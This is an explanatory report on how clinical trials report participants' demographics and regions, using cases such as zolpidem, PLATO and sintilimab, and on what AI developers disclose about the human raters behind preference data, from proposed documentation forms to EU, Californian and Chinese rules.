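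The critics' evidence is also limited, because a road test that compares average driving could miss a danger confined to the 15 percent of women with the highest blood levels. Few clinical trials are large enough to detect a difference in side effects between men and women. The FDA had good evidence of a difference in blood levels but much weaker evidence that the difference caused accidents, so its decision was at most a reasonable precaution.

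The case became much more influential than this evidence might suggest. In *Making a 'sex-difference fact'*, Zhao, DiMarco and colleagues (2023) traced how the case became a standard example of why sex differences matter in medicine. According to GenderSci Lab's *Why is the FDA keeping women up at night?*, the NIH used the case in 2014 to argue for a policy that would require researchers to study sex differences in laboratory work before human trials.

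Zolpidem is weak evidence for reporting rules, though. The FDA approved the drug before the 1993 law and the 1998 Demographic Rule, and changed the dose two decades later. Lost Women of Science's *Does sex matter when pharmaceutical companies determine the recommended dose for drugs?* quotes FDA official Ellis Unger's explanation for the delay: "our thinking evolves over time." A table showing that half the participants were women would not have revealed the problem. Researchers found it by comparing blood levels of the drug in women and men, a form of subgroup analysis.

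### From labels to patients' health

No known study shows that requiring sponsors to report who took part in trials improved patients' health. Such an effect would be hard to detect because few trials lead to a different dose or warning for one group, and because new treatments and changes in access to care also affect health.

A single label change would be easier to study. Researchers could compare women's road accidents with men's before and after the 2013 zolpidem decision, and check whether insomnia worsened. A fall in women's accidents relative to men's would be evidence that the lower dose helped, but it would not show that a reporting rule caused the dose change.

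Using group data can also harm patients, as when a subgroup analysis kept aspirin from being approved for women after a transient ischaemic attack. Any study of the rules' effect on health would need to count such mistakes as well as the successes.

### Measuring gaps and removing barriers

Critics argue that agencies have used reporting as a substitute for making it easier to take part in trials. Green and colleagues concluded that the FDA should go beyond transparency and consider "representational requirements", according to Medical Xpress (2022). Turner and colleagues also support stronger incentives, but defend better reporting, arguing that "it is difficult to improve what we do not measure".

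Both arguments have some merit. Without enrolment figures, nobody could have shown that Black participation stayed low throughout the FDA's plan. But the HHS OIG report shows that measurement achieves little when researchers cannot afford to act on it. When trials fell behind, the NIH often gave researchers more time to recruit but no more money, though it did provide extra funds in some cases. Some researchers replaced clinics that were recruiting poorly and still missed their goals.

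The binding requirement in the 1993 law changed how some researchers recruited. Watanabe reported in *NIH Applicants Adapt To Study-Population Inclusion Guidelines* that researchers were paying bus fares, buying participants lunch and opening satellite clinics to meet it. The article does not establish how many more people joined as a result.

More recent efforts also try to remove barriers. *Landmark Cancer Clinical Trials and Real-World Patient Populations* reports that educational videos have increased minority enrolment, and suggests that patient navigators, who guide people through their care, may also help. A manual for recruiting Black participants into addiction trials, *Innovative Development of Research Engagement Manual*, identifies obstacles such as strict eligibility criteria, cost and low awareness of trials.

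Other programmes bring trials closer to patients. The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, provided the initial funding for Equitable Breakthroughs in Medicine Development, a pilot that is building a network of community trial sites, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2025). Clinics that already serve poorer and minority patients would be natural partners. KFF's *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Access to Medical Advancements and Technologies* describes a survey in which most responding community health centres wanted to conduct research but were short of time and staff. A sponsor could pay for a research nurse at such a clinic. Comparing the change in enrolment there with the change at similar clinics without one would show whether the money had made a difference.

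## Experiments on how doctors and patients use trial demographics

In a controlled experiment, US doctors with many Black patients were more willing to prescribe a new diabetes drug when more of the people in its trial were Black. In a second experiment, Black patients with high blood pressure were more willing to believe a trial's result if it had included more Black participants. Both findings come from *Representation and Extrapolation* (Alsan, Durvasula and colleagues, 2022; final version in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2024). The experiments are good evidence that people care who took part in a trial once they know. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a reporting rule, because all the participants saw the demographic figures.

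### A model of learning from other people's results

Medical schools teach doctors to ask whether a trial's participants were similar enough to their own patient. Alsan and colleagues turn this question into a formula. A doctor treating a Black patient gives some probability, m, that race affects whether the drug works. Then:

perceived chance of success = m × (chance judged from Black participants alone) + (1 − m) × (chance judged from all participants)

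Trials rarely publish results by race, so the model assumes that doctors credit each group with successes in proportion to its share of participants.

Suppose a drug works for 80 of the 100 people in a trial. Before the trial, a doctor thought it had an even chance of working, but gave that belief only as much weight as two patients' results. If race doesn't affect whether the drug works, the doctor should now put the chance of success at 79 percent. If it does, the estimate depends on how many participants were Black.

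| Black participants out of 100 | Chance of success if race matters | Perceived chance if m is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 15 | 76% | 78% |
| 60 | 79% | 79% |

The first 14 extra Black participants raise the perceived chance by eight percentage points, and the next 45 raise it by only one. The model therefore predicts that adding participants from a group matters most when the trial has few of them. It also assumes the drug did better than expected. If the drug did worse than expected, more Black participants would make the doctor more certain that it does not work for Black patients.

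In this arithmetic, the number of Black participants matters more than their percentage. A trial with 60 Black participants would reveal as much about Black patients whether it enrolled 100 people or 6,000. The experiments cannot show whether doctors reason this way, because every trial the doctors saw had 1,500 participants.

In the model, a shortage of participants from a group could also sustain itself. If past trials left out a group, its members expect less from the next drug, so fewer of them volunteer and recruiting them costs more. Three survey firms quoted Alsan and colleagues prices that were 4 to 130 percent higher for Black respondents than for White ones. A developer that recruits raters through similar firms might face the same problem.

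Even a perfect demographic match between trial participants and a patient would only partly show whether the results apply to that patient. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) criticises the "wishful extrapolation" of results from volunteers with no other illnesses to ordinary patients. A trial with many Black participants, all otherwise healthy, may be a poor guide to treating a Black patient who also has kidney disease.

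### How doctors rated eight imaginary drugs

Alsan and colleagues emailed 12,192 primary care doctors, sending half of the invitations to areas with the highest shares of Black residents, and paid participants $100. Only 137 doctors completed the survey, compared with the roughly 250 Alsan had expected in the study's advance registration, *Innovation and Inequality* (2022).

Each doctor read profiles of eight imaginary diabetes drugs. The researchers randomly varied how much each drug lowered HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months), from 0.5 to 2 percentage points, and the share of trial participants who were Black, from 0 to 35 percent. Doctors then rated, from 0 to 10, how relevant the trial was to their patients and how likely they were to prescribe the drug to those with poorly controlled diabetes.

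Raising the Black share of trial participants by about ten percentage points increased doctors' willingness to prescribe a drug by 0.11 standard deviations. An extra fall of 0.44 points in HbA1c increased it by 0.28 standard deviations. On these estimates, ten more percentage points of Black participation influenced the average doctor about as much as an extra 0.17-point fall in HbA1c.

The effect was close to zero among doctors with no Black patients and about 0.2 standard deviations for a doctor whose patients were half Black. Doctors responded about equally to the drug's effectiveness whatever the race of their patients.

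Alsan and colleagues also compared doctors who had an above-median share of Black patients with those who had an above-median share of White patients. The first group's average likelihood of prescribing was 4.90 out of 10 when fewer than 5 percent of trial participants were Black, and 6.26 when at least 5 percent were. The second group's average was 6.46, so most of the gap between the groups disappeared at the higher level of Black participation. The researchers call trials above the 5 percent line representative, but 5 percent is the median Black share in real trials, and Black people make up 13.6 percent of the US population.

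The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few doctors. The 0.11 figure comes from comparing ratings given by the same doctor, and has a margin of error from about 0.05 to 0.16. A simpler comparison across all the ratings gives 0.18. There seems to be no published replication that would narrow the range.

### What patients believed, and what they planned to do

For the patient experiment, Alsan and colleagues recruited 139 Black and 136 White Americans with high blood pressure through an online survey platform. All read about the same real drug, which lowered systolic blood pressure (the upper reading) by about 15 points. Researchers had tested it in two places, one where fewer than 1 percent of participants were Black and another where 15 percent were. Each patient saw one of these figures, chosen at random.

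| | Black patients shown under 1% | Black patients shown 15% | White patients shown under 1% | White patients shown 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected the drug to work about as well for them as in the trial | 33% | 53% | 59% | 53% |
| Would ask their doctor about it | 70% | 72% | 70% | 71% |

Black patients also rated the more diverse trial as 0.78 standard deviations more relevant to them. The gap between Black and White patients' expectations almost closed. About three-quarters of this change came from higher expectations among Black patients, and the rest from a fall among White patients that could be due to chance.

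The patients' plans barely changed. The diverse trial raised Black patients' intention to ask a doctor about the drug by only two percentage points. This was the closest the experiment came to measuring action. The margin of error runs from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 17, so the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect.

In a separate experiment with 272 patients, Black respondents who saw the more diverse trial were 0.39 standard deviations more willing to join a similar trial and thought its researchers more trustworthy. White respondents showed no clear change. This fits the model's account of how underrepresentation sustains itself, although people who say they would join a trial may not enroll.

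Patients were much less confident than doctors that results from one group would apply to another. Forty percent of Black patients had no confidence that a drug tested on White patients would be safe and effective for Black patients, compared with 4 percent of the doctors who treated many Black patients. The most common reason for doubt was social and environmental differences, followed by biological ones. Similarly, 21 percent of White patients had no confidence in a drug tested entirely outside the United States.

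It is hard to say whether this caution is a mistake. Alsan and colleagues cite Green and colleagues' study of 290 approvals, in which 98 percent of the drugs with separate results for Black patients showed no difference in benefits and 91 percent showed none in side effects. But few of the drugs had such results, and many trials would have been too small to detect a difference. Alsan and colleagues also cite a review that found racial or ethnic differences in response for nearly a fifth of new drugs.

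### What hypothetical choices leave open

Neither experiment had a group that saw the drug's results without being told the participants' race. The experiments therefore measured the effect of changing who took part, whereas a reporting rule changes only what readers know. If doctors assume that 10 percent of a trial's participants were Black, and a new rule reveals that only 2 percent were, doctors with many Black patients might prescribe the drug less, even if it works equally well in everyone.

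The doctors also had unusual reason to notice race, because they first answered questions about their own patients and then read eight profiles in which the share of Black trial participants kept changing. Some may have guessed what the researchers were studying and answered accordingly. Alsan and colleagues accept that the prominence of race may have affected the size of their results. They point out, however, that a wish to please the researchers should also have influenced doctors with few Black patients, who showed no effect.

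In a follow-up survey one to three weeks later, each doctor divided $5 between a campaign to recruit the general public into trials and one to recruit underrepresented minorities. Among the 82 doctors in the analysis, those whose ratings had depended more on the share of Black trial participants gave more to the minority recruitment campaign. Their concern was probably sincere, but doctors can support wider recruitment without changing what they prescribe.

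Real prescribing also involves prices, insurance, guidelines and rival drugs, which the profiles left out. The study's only evidence on actual prescriptions is a comparison of nine disease areas. Black patients received a larger share of newly marketed drugs in areas where trials had enrolled more Black participants. HIV ranked highest on both measures, but a federal programme helps to pay for HIV drugs, and HIV researchers had spent decades working with the communities affected. The pattern held without HIV, though that left only eight areas.

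Other research suggests the effect may be weaker in different settings. Reddinger, Levine and Charness (2022), in *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, tested tailored messages on 2,621 unvaccinated Americans. Some Black and Latino respondents read that the vaccine trial had included people from their group. Neither the number of tailored messages nor the different types of message, tested together, had a detectable effect on willingness to be vaccinated. The sentence about the trial was one of about ten messages, so its effect may have been lost among the others. The comparison was also milder, because respondents who didn't see the sentence read that tens of thousands of people had taken part, not that their group was almost absent.

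In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on Reducing Curative Cancer Treatment Intensity*, 24 cancer doctors (61.5 percent) said they would be comfortable applying a trial's results to groups it underrepresented, and another 12 said they would be in some cases. Several thought the type and size of the tumour mattered more than the patient's age or race. Their view is compatible with the diabetes experiment, where the share of Black trial participants changed doctors' ratings but did not make them reject a drug outright.

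### Whether doctors see the figures at all

The experiments showed every reader the race of the trial participants, but a practicing doctor has to look for it. In the survey by Alsan and colleagues, 72 percent of doctors said that a patient had asked whether a new medicine would "work in people like me", which gives them a reason to look. Little is known about how often doctors then check a trial's baseline table. Many would not find race there, since only about half of the roughly 500 trial publications that the researchers checked reported it.

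The FDA's Drug Trials Snapshots are easier to read than a journal article. The agency's *Drug Trials Snapshots Summary Report (2015 and 2016)* counted more than 250,000 visitors in about two years, or roughly 340 a day. ClinicalTrials.gov had about 145,000 visitors a day in 2019. Neither count separates doctors from patients, students or investors, or shows whether a visit affected anyone's treatment.

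Doctors are also short of time. Wang, Davis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* that doctors need concise information they can use during an appointment, including benefits alongside harms and comparisons with other treatments. Insurers have more time to study the evidence, and one coverage decision can affect thousands of patients. A demographic table might therefore be more useful to an insurer or a guideline committee than to an individual doctor.

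### Who would read about a rater pool

Like a doctor, a company choosing a chatbot for its customers judges a product on behalf of other people. If it behaved like the doctors in the experiment, it would care about the raters' backgrounds mainly when its customers came from a group that rater pools tend to leave out. An auditor could use the same information to decide which groups' prompts to test first, a regulator could ask the developer for more evidence, and a researcher could reweight the preference data before reusing it. An ordinary user can do little except adjust how much they trust the system.

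*Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) tested how 597 people responded to seeing racial diversity in an AI system's training data or among the people who labelled the data. Both kinds of information led participants to expect a fairer system, and this expectation was associated with greater trust. That trust could be misplaced if majority votes had removed the minority's views from the data, because users would see that the labellers were diverse but not that some of their views had been discarded.

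Users may also overlook problems in the training data. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) reports three experiments, with 769 participants in total, on a system that recognised emotions in faces. In some versions, all the unhappy faces in the training data were Black. Most participants noticed no bias, according to Penn State, where one of the researchers works. Participants generally judged the system by its performance, although Black participants were more likely to see a problem when the unhappy faces were all Black. Users may find a plain statement about diversity easier to absorb than a pattern they must spot across a set of photographs.

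In an earlier experiment, reported in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) showed 430 people faces from a similar system's supposed training data, with accurate or inaccurate labels. Accurate labels made the data seem more credible, which increased trust in the system unless participants then saw it perform in a racially biased way. However, their wish to use the system again did not fall after they saw the bias, according to Penn State.

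These results concern image recognition and members of the public, so they are a weak guide to how a professional would respond to information about a chatbot's raters. Unlike a doctor, who cannot test a drug on thousands of patients before prescribing it, a company can try a model on thousands of its own customers' questions before buying it. Information about raters would be most useful to the company where such tests work badly, such as for rare harms or groups it cannot easily recruit as testers.

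In a study based on a survey of 44 AI practitioners and 16 interviews, practitioners often gave rater diversity a low priority, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. They believed that many tasks had definite right answers and that training could make raters objective. People with this view might skip a table of raters' backgrounds, even for tasks where opinions differ.

In an experiment, researchers could give purchasing staff the documentation for several models, randomly varying the reported makeup of the rater pool and omitting it for some staff. The staff would each choose a model, and the researchers would measure how well each choice served the company's customers. Unlike the drug experiments, this design would show whether disclosure itself changed decisions and whether it improved them.

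## Reporting where participants live

Alsan and colleagues found that some patients distrust drugs tested entirely abroad. US law still allows the FDA to approve such a drug if the sponsor shows that the results apply to American patients and medical practice.

### The US test for foreign data

Section 314.106 of the FDA's regulations, which FindLaw's *Foreign data* reproduces, sets three conditions for an application that relies only on foreign trials:

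- the data apply to the US population and to US medical practice;
- investigators of recognised competence carried out the studies;
- the data are valid without an FDA inspection or, if the FDA considers one necessary, it can confirm them by inspecting the site or in some other way.

If an application fails any of these, the FDA cannot approve it on foreign data alone. The regulation also requires the agency to apply the policy flexibly, depending on the drug and the data. In slides published with Singh's *FDA Opening Remarks* (2022), the FDA reviewer Paz Vellanki named three situations that might justify flexibility: an unmet medical need, a rare disease and a new class of drug.

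The first condition covers medical practice as well as people. A trial whose patients closely resembled Americans could still fail it, for example by comparing the new drug with a treatment that US doctors had abandoned.

### Planning for differences between regions

Regulators and drug companies agree on common technical standards through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its 1998 guideline, E5, covered companies that had tested a drug in one region and wanted to sell it in another. As Vellanki describes it, the second region's regulator first checks whether the original trials meet its own standards, including those for the comparison treatment and the main outcome. It then considers whether "ethnic factors" might change the drug's effect. These can be intrinsic to the patient, such as genes, age and body weight, or extrinsic, such as diet and medical practice. If either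 kind could matter, the company runs a "bridging" study in the new region. These studies were often small and not randomised, and patients had to wait for the drug until they were done.

ICH's *General Principles for Planning and Design of Multi-Regional Clinical Trials* (2017), known as E17, favours a single trial that runs in several regions under one protocol. Such a trial starts from the assumption that the drug works equally well everywhere, and its planners decide in advance how to check this:

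1. They identify the factors most likely to vary between regions and change the drug's effect, and arrange to record them for every participant.
2. They decide how many participants each region will supply. Matching each region's share of patients makes recruitment fastest but can leave some regions with hardly anyone. Equal numbers are best for detecting differences but can slow recruitment. ICH recommends a balance, with no region dominating.
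3. They state which regions they will combine. Canada and the United States often go together because their medical practice is similar. Planners can also combine people across borders, such as Hispanic participants in North and South America.
4. They specify one main analysis of the overall effect, then a check for differences between regions large enough to matter to patients.
5. If the check finds a difference, they look for an explanation, starting with the factors they identified beforehand.

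The last step matters because ICH regards region as a "surrogate" for other factors, many of them unknown. Suppose a drug works best in severe disease, and patients in one region are sicker when they enter the trial. The drug will appear to work better in that region, but a severely ill patient elsewhere should benefit just as much. A doctor who knew only the regional results would underestimate how much the drug could help that patient.

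### PLATO and the dose of aspirin

The best-known puzzling regional result came from PLATO, a trial that finished years before ICH wrote E17. It compared ticagrelor, which prevents blood clots, with an older drug, clopidogrel, in 18,624 patients in 43 countries. All the patients had already had a heart attack or a related emergency, and almost all took aspirin too. The main outcome was a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular disease.

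The trial reported its results as hazard ratios, which divide the rate of these events on ticagrelor by the rate on clopidogrel, so a ratio below 1 favours ticagrelor. The overall figure comes from ticagrelor's label, as reproduced in the directory NDCList. MDedge's *Ticagrelor Okayed, But With High-Dose Aspirin Warning* gives the figures inside and outside the United States, and the New England Journal of Medicine reported the high-dose figure on its blog.

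| Patients | Hazard ratio | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.84 (95% interval 0.77 to 0.92) | Yes |
| Outside the United States | 0.81 | Yes |
| United States | 1.27 | No |
| United States, at least 300 mg of aspirin a day | 1.62 (95% interval 0.99 to 2.64) | No |

Ticagrelor reduced the risk by 16 percent overall, but patients in North America did slightly worse on it because of the US results. The label gives a p-value of 0.009 for the difference between US and other patients, which means that if country made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about nine times in 1,000.

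This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers compared many kinds of patients. If they had made 30 independent comparisons and no group truly differed, they would have had a 24 percent chance of at least one result this extreme. However, the US results were worse for both heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths, which the label gives as a reason to take the difference seriously.

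The main possible explanation other than chance was aspirin dose. Doctors in the trial could choose the long-term dose, and 54 percent of US patients took more than 300 mg a day, compared with about 2 percent elsewhere. Ticagrelor did better than clopidogrel among patients on 100 mg or less, and the pattern by dose was similar inside and outside the United States. Researchers checked many other differences between the regions, including the use of surgery and stents, and only aspirin dose seemed to explain the result.

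This evidence is also limited because nobody assigned the aspirin doses at random, so patients on high doses may have differed in other ways. Searching through many possible explanations can also turn up a false one by chance, just as searching through many subgroups can. In *Ticagrelor Compared With Clopidogrel by Geographic Region*, Mahaffey reported that two independent analyses had pointed to aspirin, but accepted that chance alone could explain the regional difference.

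The FDA approved ticagrelor in 2011 without having to decide between the two explanations. It added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, to the label that more than 100 mg of aspirin a day makes the drug less effective. Higher doses had no proven advantage for these patients, so the restriction would do them little harm even if the US result was due to chance. The agency could have denied the drug to Americans, as it had once approved aspirin for stroke prevention in men only. Because the trial had recorded aspirin doses, the agency could instead approve the drug and warn doctors to keep the aspirin dose low.

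### Sintilimab and an outdated comparison

Sintilimab helps the immune system attack tumours. Its makers, Innovent and Eli Lilly, sought US approval to market it for a common form of lung cancer based on ORIENT-11, a trial of 397 patients, all in China. Patients received chemotherapy with either sintilimab or a placebo. The median time before the cancer grew or the patient died was 8.9 months with sintilimab and 5.0 months with placebo, with a hazard ratio of 0.48.

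In Vellanki's slides, the FDA first objected to the trial's comparison group, which received chemotherapy and a placebo, though it did not dispute that sintilimab beat the placebo. In August 2018, three days before the first patient enrolled, the agency gave full approval to a similar drug, pembrolizumab, for use with chemotherapy. Pembrolizumab had roughly halved the death rate in its own trial, so US doctors would no longer have given these patients chemotherapy alone. China did not approve that combination until March 2019, so chemotherapy alone was still normal treatment there when the trial began. ORIENT-11 also had no formal test of whether patients lived longer, which the FDA had come to expect for such drugs.

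The participants differed from US patients as well, although those in the pembrolizumab trial were hardly a perfect match:

| | US patients (approximate) | Pembrolizumab trial, 16 countries | ORIENT-11, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 79% | 94% | 0% |
| Black | 15% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Asian | 6% | 2.9% | 100% |
| Male | 50% | 59% | 76% |
| Current or former smokers | 85% | 88% | 65% |
| Median age | 70 | 64 | 61 |

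The FDA had approved pembrolizumab based on a trial with very few Black patients, so a poor racial match could not by itself have ruled out sintilimab. Other differences were harder to judge. For instance, 69 percent of ORIENT-11's patients had taken herbal medicines, whose effects were unknown. The companies' modelling suggested that White and Chinese patients processed sintilimab similarly, but the companies had data on only 39 US patients, five of them Black.

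In February 2022 an FDA advisory committee voted 14 to 1 that the companies should first run at least one more trial to show that the results applied to US patients and care. The FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022) record that members found the evidence of safety and effectiveness convincing and did not expect very different results in Americans, but thought nobody had shown that the results would be similar. The dissenting member agreed that multi-regional trials were ideal but did not want to make them a fixed requirement. The following month, the FDA declined to approve the drug.

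Flexible rules can also be hard to predict. The Cancer Letter's *In a 14:1 vote, ODAC nixes a PD-1 drug developed in China* (2022) explains that the companies ran the trial to win approval in China, and applied to the FDA after they came to believe the agency would accept data from one country. According to Citeline's *Casualty Of Change?*, Innovent said it had relied on 2019 comments by Richard Pazdur, head of the FDA's cancer centre. Pazdur replied that the agency's thinking had since changed.

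A trial run in several regions can still include too few patients from one country. Targeted Oncology's *ODAC Votes STARGLO Trial Not Applicable to US Patients With DLBCL* (2025) describes an international trial of glofitamab, a lymphoma drug, in which 48 percent of patients were in Asia and 9 percent in the United States. The FDA's oncology advisory committee voted 8 to 1 that the results did not apply to US patients. With so few Americans, the trial would have needed about 12 times as many participants to detect a US difference as large as the drug's overall effect.

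Medical practice again seemed to explain part of the regional difference. OncLive's *FDA ODAC Votes Against the Applicability of STARGLO Data* reports that 65 percent of the Asian group had refused a stem cell transplant, compared with 7 percent of the others, and that the Asian patients were typically nine years younger. Roche (2025), the drug's maker, argued that neither region nor race determined how well patients responded. In July 2025, the FDA declined to approve this use of the drug, according to AJMC (2025).

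### Proposals to bar data from China

In 2026 the House Appropriations Committee proposed, in its report on the FDA's funding, to bar the agency from considering data from trial sites in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea when a sponsor asks permission to test a drug in people. Newberger and colleagues think the ban would not affect Phase 3 trials. It would start a year after the funding bill became law, but Hogan Lovells' *House committee report signals limits on foreign clinical data* notes that it appears only in the non-binding report. BioCentury's *Proposed ban on China clinical trial data reflects deep concerns in Washington* (2026) judged it unlikely to survive.

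Supporters of the ban make several arguments, which require different evidence. Trials in both countries can show whether Chinese results apply to Americans. Data integrity is a separate matter, because falsified results are of no use in either country. Bollyky (2026), in *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation*, told Congress that China had cracked down on falsified data, but that the FDA did too little to check. In one study of 2,732 FDA inspections of clinical research between 2016 and 2023, 20 took place in China and 93 percent in the United States.

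Other arguments concern economic and political rivalry. According to Bollyky, China's share of new trials worldwide rose from 1 percent in 2009 to about 30 percent in 2024, and early trials there are three to five times faster than in the United States and cost a third to half as much. The Appropriations Committee worries that this work transfers expertise to an adversary. This concern might justify a trade restriction, but it has no bearing on whether a drug works. A ban could also make US trials more dangerous. Hogan Lovells notes that sponsors must already tell the FDA about earlier human experience with a drug, and reviewers who could not consider Chinese data might miss a harm that had appeared there.

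A different committee, the House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China, took up the issue in November. IANS's *US House panel seeks curbs on Chinese drug-trial data* (2026) reports that the committee recommended barring results from Chinese military hospitals and from sites in Xinjiang, where critics accuse China of abusing the Uyghur minority. The committee's *FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital* (2026) describes one site's refusal to admit inspectors. An investigator there allegedly obstructed the FDA in 2021 and 2024 by demanding that inspectors recognise China's claim to Taiwan. The committee also said that five large US drugmakers had agreed not to start any more trials at military hospitals.

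The committee's chairman had already asked the FDA to reject Chinese data unless the agency had inspected the trial site within the previous 12 months. This requirement would address data integrity more directly than a national ban, and the FDA could apply it to any country. At the recent rate of about three inspections a year, however, it would exclude nearly all Chinese trials.

BioCentury's *Thin evidence underpins Congress' probe of China trial consent* (2026) found little evidence to support the committee's inquiry into whether Chinese participants had given informed consent, and noted that the ethical problems the inquiry raised also occur outside China. Not every setback for a drug from China concerns its origin. According to Gardner's *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* (2026), the FDA's stated reason for rejecting the lung cancer drug ivonescimab in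 November 2026 was that the drug had not initially been shown to extend survival.

### What a rater's country may stand for

In these cases, a trial's country was a proxy for the patients' biology, the other medicines they took, the comparison treatment or the trustworthiness of the site. A rater's country can be just as ambiguous.

| Country may stand for | How it could affect ratings | What to report |
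|---|---|---|
| Language | Raters may miss a slur or a joke in their second language | Languages of the outputs and instructions; raters' fluency |
| Law | Raters may mark speech as harmful because it is illegal where they live, or fear approving criticism of their government | Whether raters were to apply local law, company policy or their own views |
| Social norms | Advice about alcohol or dating may seem ordinary in one place and offensive in another | Where raters grew up; relevant attitudes, if they agree to share them |
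| Pay | A low rate per item may encourage haste | Rate, method of payment and time spent per item |
| Vendor practice | Vendors may train raters differently or drop those who disagree with an answer key | Vendor, training and rules for rejecting work |

Suppose that in each of two countries, raters with enough time mark 30 percent of a set of outputs as harmful, while hurried raters mark 10 percent. If 80 percent of raters in the first country have enough time but only 30 percent in the second do, the first country's raters will mark 26 percent of outputs as harmful and the second's 16 percent. A developer who knew only the raters' countries might conclude that people in the second country were more tolerant and adjust its model to suit them. The country figures would be informative only if the developer also reported the raters' working conditions.

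The choice of comparison matters for raters too, as it did for sintilimab. If raters in Germany compare a new model with last year's version, while raters in India compare it with a strong current rival, the new model will probably win more often in Germany, even if the two groups have the same tastes.

Some of ICH's precautions would carry over easily to annotation. It advises sponsors to use symptom scales validated in each language and to check translated documents by translating them back. It also warns that patients in some cultures report certain side effects more readily, even when the effects are no more common. A developer could check translated rating instructions by translating them back, and could give raters in every country some of the same outputs to judge.

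Using more than one vendor in each country would also help. If one vendor supplied all the Kenyan raters and another all the American ones, no analysis of those ratings could separate the effect of country from the effect of vendor. If two vendors each worked in both countries, the developer could compare raters from different countries under the same vendor. To study the effect of language, the developer might combine raters across borders, as E17 allows for patients, and compare Spanish speakers in Mexico and the United States with English speakers in both.

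## What AI developers must and do disclose about raters

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's training-data law requires an AI developer to state how many raters it used, who they were, where they lived or what they earned. Researchers have proposed forms for recording these facts since 2018, but using the forms is voluntary, and some large developers publish almost nothing about their raters. The best-documented rater pools belong to research datasets such as Meta's Community Alignment.

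### Forms that researchers have proposed

Bender and Friedman proposed the data statement in 2018 for datasets of written or spoken language. They worried that a system built on one community's language would work badly for others, and that users would have no way to foresee this. A data statement should give the raters' age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training, but it need not give their pay. It should give the same details about the people who wrote the rating guidelines, whose assumptions can affect every label.

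"Datasheets for Datasets", which Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, lists many questions for developers to answer about their data but few about raters. The main one is who helped to collect the data (students, crowdworkers or contractors, for example) and how much they were paid. A developer could complete a datasheet without giving any rater's age or country.

CrowdWorkSheets, which Díaz and colleagues published in 2022, deals specifically with raters. Its questions follow the stages of a project:

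- **Task.** Which parts of the task are subjective? How did the developer check that the instructions were clear?
- **Selection.** Did the developer choose raters by demographic group? Does the pool include the communities that the finished model may affect?
- **Platform and pay.** Which platform supplied the raters, and what standard did the developer use to set their pay?
- **Analysis.** Did the developer look for patterns in raters' disagreements? How did individual answers become final labels?
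- **Release.** Do raters know how the developer will share the data, and can they withdraw their answers?

To answer the question about affected communities, the developer has to compare its raters with the target population, which a list of ages and ethnicities does not do. The answer to the question about final labels could show that a majority vote had removed a minority's views. But CrowdWorkSheets asks for the pool's demographic figures only if the developer has them, which leaves the same gap as in the US trial registry.

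Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition that includes AI companies and campaign groups, gives the most attention to pay in its *Transparency Template* (2024). It asks each development team whether pay exceeds a living wage, whether raters earn by the task or by the hour, and whether the rate covers time spent on training and reading instructions. Without that last detail, a published rate can mislead. A rater who earns $20 an hour but does an unpaid hour of reading for every four hours of rating earns $16 per hour worked.

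### What the law asks

None of the main legal texts requires a developer to state raters' demographics, location, number or pay. The table shows how close each text comes to requiring information about raters.

| Text | Nearest it comes to raters | Who receives the answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | How the developer obtained and selected its data | EU and national regulators, on request |
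| EU AI Act, training-content summary | The main sources of training data | The public |
| EU Code of Practice, documentation form (voluntary) | The methods and resources used to annotate data | EU and national regulators, on request |
| California's AB 2013 | The types of labels in the data | The public |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | The rules that raters follow | Regulators, during inspections |

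The EU duties have applied to new general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since 2 August 2025. The public summary follows a template that the European Commission issued shortly before that date, and it covers all stages of training, including the later ones that use preference data. The template has headings for public datasets, private datasets from third parties, web crawling, user data and synthetic data (data that a model generated), but none for raters' judgments. A developer would probably mention those judgments under private data or in the catch-all section at the end.

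The Code of Practice helps developers comply with the Act, and its documentation form comes closest to covering raters. The form's term "resources" could include the number of raters, the vendors that hired them and the cost, but a developer could also answer by naming its rating software. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only its safety chapter, so neither committed to using the form.

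AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data online. A developer could meet the requirement on labels by stating that the labels were choices between two responses, without saying who made those choices. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on the same day, mainly concerns catastrophic risks and does not require disclosures about raters.

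China's measures, in force since August 2023, regulate the rating work itself. A developer must write clear rules for raters, train the raters and check samples of their work. These steps may make the labels more consistent, but the public learns nothing from them about who the raters are.

A regulator can see the answers on the EU's Code of Practice form but the public cannot, as with the annual counts that drug sponsors send to the FDA. But the FDA asks for numbers by age group, sex and race, while the EU form has one open question. Developers' answers will probably vary widely, as racial categories do in journal articles on trials.

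### From InstructGPT to the 2025 flagship models

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT described its raters in unusual detail for a commercial model. It named the two services that supplied them, Upwork and Scale AI, and included extracts from their instructions. It also gave the results of a voluntary, anonymous survey that 19 raters answered. About half were Southeast Asian and nearly a third were White. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 percent each, followed by American at 17 percent. Three-quarters were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a degree.

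These percentages look more precise than they are. Twenty-two percent was only four people, and about half of the 40 or so contractors are missing from the results. Still, they show that few of the raters who answered were American, which readers might not have guessed about a US company's model.

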